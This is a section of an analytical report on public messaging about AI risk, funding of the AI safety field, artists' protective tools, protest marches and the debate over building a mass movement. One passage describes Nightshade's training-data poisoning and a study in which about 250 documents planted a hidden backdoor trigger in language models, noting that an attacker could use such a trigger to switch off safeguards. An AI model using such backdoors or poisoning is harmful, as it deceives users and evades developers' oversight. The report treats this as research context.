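FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested messages about other present harms. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the institute surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves and compared people who read a short message with people who read none. The messages covered biased data, corporate power, human responsibility and similar subjects, but not extinction.

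Some messages improved people's understanding of bias. One described AI as an "echo" of society's biases. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by only 1.75% with this message alone, but by 6.5% with a version that also mentioned powerful people's control over AI. The results the institute published to support its advice are about understanding, so they don't show that the messages would help pass a law.

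A campaign about bias could weaken the argument about losing control. In one test, FrameWorks treated the belief that AI doesn't need humans to function as a misconception, and messages about the people behind AI reduced that belief by about 4% to 6%. Such messages make sense for holding developers responsible for biased software, but someone who learns that AI can do nothing useful without people may find it harder to believe that a system could escape human control. FrameWorks did not test for this effect, and an advocate could avoid it by explaining that people remain responsible for systems that act without supervision.

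None of these experiments tested artists' grievances separately, so they can't show whether sympathy for artists makes people more likely to support safety rules. Seismic had no theme on copyright, likeness or creative work. FrameWorks came closest by asking about laws that would make companies publish details of their training data or get permission to use personal data, but published artwork differs from personal data such as medical records. The results on jobs may not apply to artists either, because many people who fear for their own jobs also enjoy using image generators.

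### The Hugging Face incident in focus groups

The research firm Engagious tested a spoken case for AI regulation that combined the two kinds of argument. In July and August 2026, it held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script began with present problems, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and possible laws.

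In July the script supported its claims about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

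This is the most direct evidence that a visible incident can make the theoretical argument believable, but it comes only from focus groups. Engagious published no scores, and it changed the script in other ways, such as acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. It was also looking for a message that would build support for regulation. It described the opposing script it tested as full of weak arguments, so a stronger opposing script might have persuaded more people.

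Most of the participants had not heard of the incident beforehand. The public and policymakers learn of Birkland's focusing events at the same time, but much of the public learned of the break-in later than policymakers did. Members of Congress were already writing bills about rogue AI when these voters had still not heard of it. The incident seems to have affected the public mainly when advocates cited it as an example, and much less by causing an outcry when it was reported.

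The July groups also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted specific measures. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently. Legislators may therefore be able to win public support for testing and incident reports without convincing voters that AI could kill everyone.

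## Effects on the AI safety field: people, money and alliances

Arguments about existential risk and public controversy over generative AI can also affect policy by attracting people and money, because somebody has to pay the specialists who draft proposals in the years before governments are ready to act. People persuaded that AI could cause human extinction have built a research field whose largest funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Artists' grievances have attracted much less money, but they have led to protective software, a certification scheme and coalitions with famous members.

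### Who joined after 2022

One analyst counted about 400 people working full-time on AI safety in 2022, roughly 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025 the count had reached about 1,100. Technical staff had doubled to 600, and policy, governance and advocacy staff had grown fivefold to 500.

The field was already growing before ChatGPT, so the warnings of 2023 did not cause all of this growth. The analyst's 2022 trend line projected 484 technical staff for 2025, and the later count was 620. Some of the difference may come from a more thorough search for organisations. The count omits many university researchers and Chinese institutes, and includes some people who study AI ethics more broadly.

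Governments account for part of the growth. About 135 of the 1,100 worked for Britain's safety institute, its American counterpart or the EU's AI Office, none of which existed in 2022.

Competition for training places has become intense. MATS, a research programme based in Berkeley, had 31 fellows and seven mentors in its first full-scale cohort, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. That cohort's acceptance rate was 33%, implying fewer than 100 applicants, and the rate later fell to 4.3%, according to a discussion of the online essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. After three and a half years, MATS had trained more than 450 researchers, and it reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. Many work for AI companies.

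According to a separate estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier. The field is short of experienced researchers to supervise them, so it can do less useful research than the number of recruits suggests.

MATS's employment figures don't show why people applied, and individual accounts give different reasons. John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who predicts that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. Sherman now runs a group that campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, had switched to AI safety in 2021, before ChatGPT or the public warnings. One critic in the discussion about MATS claims that half its participants finish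 the program unable to explain why AI might be an existential risk. That is an outsider's impression, but if it is even partly right, some recruits are drawn more by the research career than by the argument about existential risk.

### Where the money came from

Funding rose unevenly after the warnings. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. FTX went bankrupt that November. The largest increases came in 2025 and 2026, according to the records of two of the main funders.

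| Year | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million (outside estimate) | $33 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $41 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $35 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | $64 million |

Coefficient Giving's figures from 2024 onwards come from its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and cover technical research, security and training. The 2023 figure comes from an outside analysis and is probably too low for a fair comparison, because the same analysis put Coefficient's 2024 spending at only $63.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports some other causes.

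The head of Coefficient's AI safety grants attributes the increase to rapid progress in AI, coding agents, the revenue growth of AI companies and personal experience of using the models. Coefficient also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. The stated reasons do not include the 2023 letters or any public scandal. These funders had accepted the theoretical argument years earlier, and they began spending faster because AI had improved.

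Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected spending for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. Many of its figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The total includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

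### What artists' grievances produced

Computer scientists helped artists within months of the ArtStation protest. In March 2023 Ben Zhao, Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a free program that makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. People barely notice the changes, but a model that trains on the picture learns the wrong style. For example, it might learn an abstract style from a realistic charcoal portrait.

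Nightshade, which the same team released in January 2024, goes further by damaging models that train on altered pictures. A model that learns from enough of them might draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil a single concept in a version of Stable Diffusion. The team wanted to make it expensive for companies to ignore artists' refusals.

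Neither program helps with pictures that companies have already collected. Researchers in Zurich showed in 2024 that simple techniques, such as enlarging an image with ordinary software, could remove much of Glaze's protection. The Chicago team has released updates, but they don't protect copies that people have already downloaded.

Nightshade is connected to severe risks because it is a form of data poisoning, in which someone alters training data to change how a model behaves. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models of several sizes. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, but an attacker could try to plant one that switched off a model's safeguards. Others started research on data poisoning, but artists' grievance led to a well-known demonstration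 that a small number of altered files can affect a model.

Research on memorised training data also serves both causes. In January 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to reproduce about 100 of its training pictures almost exactly. The artists did not inspire this research, since Carlini had earlier done similar work on language models out of concern for privacy. But their lawyers could use it to argue that a model contains copies of the artists' work. The research also suggests that developers can't rely on training to hide what was in the data, so a company that doesn't want its model to repeat instructions for making a weapon has a good reason to remove them before training.

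Other efforts have little to do with severe risks. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, founded Fairly Trained in January 2024 to certify models whose developers had permission to use their training data, though a certified model could still be dangerous. The Human Artistry Campaign, launched in March 2023, brings together unions and trade groups to press for consent, credit and payment.

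The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and other film-makers launched the Creators Coalition on AI in December 2025. Its agenda is broader and includes jobs and protection against misuse. According to Manifund, the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, listed a $1 million grant to Gordon-Levitt's media company, HITRECORD, among its 2025 grants. At least one safety group therefore thinks reaching people in the arts is worth paying for.

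Humanity AI is the largest new philanthropic effort on the social effects of AI. Ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mellon, announced it in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Artists are one of its concerns, along with democracy, education, culture, jobs and security.

One member of Humanity AI, the Packard Foundation, also funds work on severe risks. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings where leading scientists from different countries discuss reducing risks from AI. The grants are small, and the foundation doesn't describe them as part of Humanity AI, but they show that a funder can support both kinds of work.

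### Why safety money rarely went to artists

In 2023 an organiser who worked with artists asked safety funders to pay for European lawsuits over training data. Researchers who studied present harms were already helping artists but had little money, and the organiser thought unconditional funding would make them less hostile to the safety field. Opponents replied that lawsuits would alienate sympathetic employees at AI companies, that image generators posed no existential risk, and that independent safety researchers needed open datasets.

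A supporter compared the plan with an environmental group helping residents who oppose a coal plant because it would spoil their view. The group doesn't need to care about the view, since stopping the plant also prevents its emissions. The comparison would work only if the lawsuits stopped companies from training models rather than just making them pay, and Anthropic kept training models after settling with authors.

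Money and social background contribute to the mistrust. Much early safety funding came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, a former Biden official says that people on the left in Washington regard effective altruists as "the devil". The field also has few women and few people from poorer countries. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, asks how researchers who have never met people like him could know what those people need.

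Some insiders agree with part of this criticism. In a 2024 survey, 17 prominent safety experts most often criticized their own field as too theoretical and too insular. One of them, Daniel Filan, compared the field's ties to AI companies with a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. An illustrator whose work an AI company copied has reason to distrust an ally whose friends work there.

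### The marches in London and San Francisco

In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence (2025), a publication about protest movements, wrote that no mass movement was holding AI to account, and described the 2023 Hollywood strikes as a spark of resistance. In February 2026, several separate campaigns on AI marched together in London.

In late February 2026, the march passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that 300 people attended at its peak, and the organisers counted 500 over the whole day. It was the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, though tiny for a London demonstration. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

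PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful models, organised the march with another group, Pull the Plug. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug in late 2025. Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centers that weekend, supported the march.

The marchers' reasons varied. Three authors and illustrators of picture books came because AI companies were copying their work and, they feared, replacing them. One had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Others talked about how much water data centers use. A speaker who had won a lawsuit against Apple attacked the power of technology companies and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, marchers chanted about jobs, personal data and children. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's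 degree in computational intelligence, doubted that existing models could cause a catastrophe but still feared extinction.

They also wanted different things. PauseAI wanted a pause, while Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people whose decisions about AI would be legally binding. A musician suggested licensing legitimate uses and banning the rest. Several marchers thought most people had little need for AI at all, which is very different from wanting its benefits later and more safely. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, acknowledged that they did not agree on everything but said they had all concluded that AI development should slow down.

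That was enough for a march but would be difficult to turn into a bill. A legislator could satisfy the illustrators with a licensing law that left out the pause. An assembly might also decide against a pause after hearing the evidence, and Pull the Plug's supporters would presumably have to accept that. The organisers sensibly ended the day with small discussion groups where people could disagree.

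The San Francisco protest that March, called Stop the AI Race, had a narrower purpose. Protesters demanded, among other things, that AI companies' leaders commit to pausing if all the others did. Transformer reported that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office, most of them men and nearly all white. Nate Soares, who also gave his Harvard talk that month, spoke at the protest.

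The London protest covered a wider set of causes and drew somewhat more people, but the two events don't show that breadth was the reason, because they took place in different countries, with different organisers and histories of protest. Neither led to an enacted policy. OpenAI and Anthropic partly paused training that summer in response to their models' behaviour, not to the protests.

### McCoy and Sherman's case for a broad movement

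Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI whatever safety experts do. He expects the organised groups that take part to shape the laws, and the safety field's concerns to be left out if it has no voters behind it. He also thinks AI companies will always have too much money and political influence for a persuasive argument to overcome. Workers, customers and voters could supply the power the field lacks, but he says they will march about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. McCoy traces these problems to the same cause, a few unaccountable billionaires with too much power.

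Sherman cares most about extinction risk but wants to address it by what he calls "side roads". He wants ordinary people to talk to their own communities about AI, and he wants to make unsafe AI bad for business. The online essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds that an organised public might protect a safety rule once the industry starts lobbying against it. Biden's order is a discouraging example, though, because organised support for its other provisions did not save them.

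AI campaigners often take the climate movement as their model. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, says climate groups can use very different tactics because they agree on one goal, limiting the rise in temperature. AI campaigners have no equivalent goal. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the example of the campaign against the slave trade, which persuaded the British public quickly. Even so, 20 years passed between the founding of its main committee in 1787 and the law that banned the trade, which is too long for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

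### Leicht's case against one

The policy writer Anton Leicht made the opposing case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), arguing that campaigners would either fail to build a movement or lose control of it.

- Useful safety policy changes as AI changes. A movement built around a fixed demand, such as a pause at the level of GPT-4, would soon be campaigning for something obsolete, and members might treat a change of demand as betrayal.
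- A fall in the risk of extinction is invisible. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see how many people die on the roads. AI campaigners have no such number to keep them on course.
- Anger at technology companies, environmental worries and other popular causes would take over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that did nothing for safety.
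- If funders created the movement, opponents could dismiss even genuine public concern as manufactured. Leicht thinks senators removed the federal ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because the opposition to it looked genuine.
- Newspapers would associate careful researchers with the movement's most extreme members, and the researchers' credibility is one of the field's main assets.

Leicht accepts some alliances, but he recommends separate groups for particular interests, such as artists' interest in copyright. His model is Encode, a youth group that has campaigned against AI-generated child abuse images. He and McCoy therefore disagree mainly about whether illustrators, parents and people afraid of extinction should belong to one movement or cooperate occasionally from separate organisations.

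His first point is weaker than it looks, because laws written by experts can also become obsolete. The AI Act still contains the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which he cites as an example of an outdated demand. But a law can let officials change a number, which is easier than changing the minds of thousands of campaigners. The point about manufactured support is also uncertain, since Leicht acknowledges that PauseAI contributed a little to the campaign against the federal ban, which succeeded anyway.

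Leicht's strongest argument is his warning about a takeover by other causes. In the Cruz–Blackburn deal, for example, politicians tried to satisfy only the popular causes. But the public already ranks extinction last among AI's dangers in Seismic's message test, so safety advocates who stay outside a coalition may also get nothing.

Even small factual disputes can strain an alliance. Nguyen, the former climate activist, thinks passionate people who misunderstand the problem would overwhelm safety advocates, and cites claims about data centers' water use. The online essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that correcting those claims isn't worth the support the field loses by doing so. Both could be right, in which case researchers would have to choose between keeping allies and keeping their reputation for accuracy.

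### Evidence that could decide between them

The best test would be a deal that gives a coalition's largest members what they want and drops the rules on severe risks. McCoy's approach would look much stronger if unions, artists and parents' groups kept opposing the deal, but if they accepted it, Leicht would have been right about whose concerns survive. The Great American AI Act draft was a partial test. Unions and consumer groups joined safety groups in objecting to it, which favours McCoy a little, although those unions and consumer groups also had their own reasons to defend state powers.

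To test the claim about manufactured support, researchers could show legislative staff the same appeal from constituents, tell only half of the staff that a large safety funder had paid for the campaign, and compare the responses. Campaign groups could also track how many members they keep when they change a demand. The number of marchers would be much weaker evidence, because Leicht never claimed that a broad movement would be small.

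### Industry money

The AI industry has had its own large political fund since August 2025, when Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It set out to support candidates who favour AI development and oppose those who don't. By April 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million, according to Transformer.

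Safety philanthropy is now much larger than that, but American charities can't legally spend money on election campaigns, so a billion dollars for research and training can't directly protect a legislator the industry wants to unseat. Campaigners can raise political money separately, and Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. But accepting an AI company's money makes it harder to win over people who already think the safety field is too close to the industry.

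### The risk of violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by a Stop AI activist. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Before dawn on April 10, 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters who was reportedly carrying a list of other AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written about existential risk and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. Within two days police arrested two more people over shots fired at the house, but they reportedly had no connection to the man.

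PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in the safety field also quickly condemned the attack, while many social media users outside the field celebrated it.

Violent rhetoric had worried safety organisations before. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement, then parted ways with him about two weeks later, after recordings surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want the labs shut. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's administrators now say they don't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence.

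Both sides of the argument about a movement can cite the attack. It illustrates Leicht's fear that the public will judge researchers by the most extreme people who share their concerns. Transformer argues that experts raised the alarm without giving frightened people anything useful to do, and that decades of climate campaigning led to less violence than one might expect. But the suspect had already found PauseAI, which offers lawful protest and lobbying, so having such an outlet evidently isn't enough for everyone.
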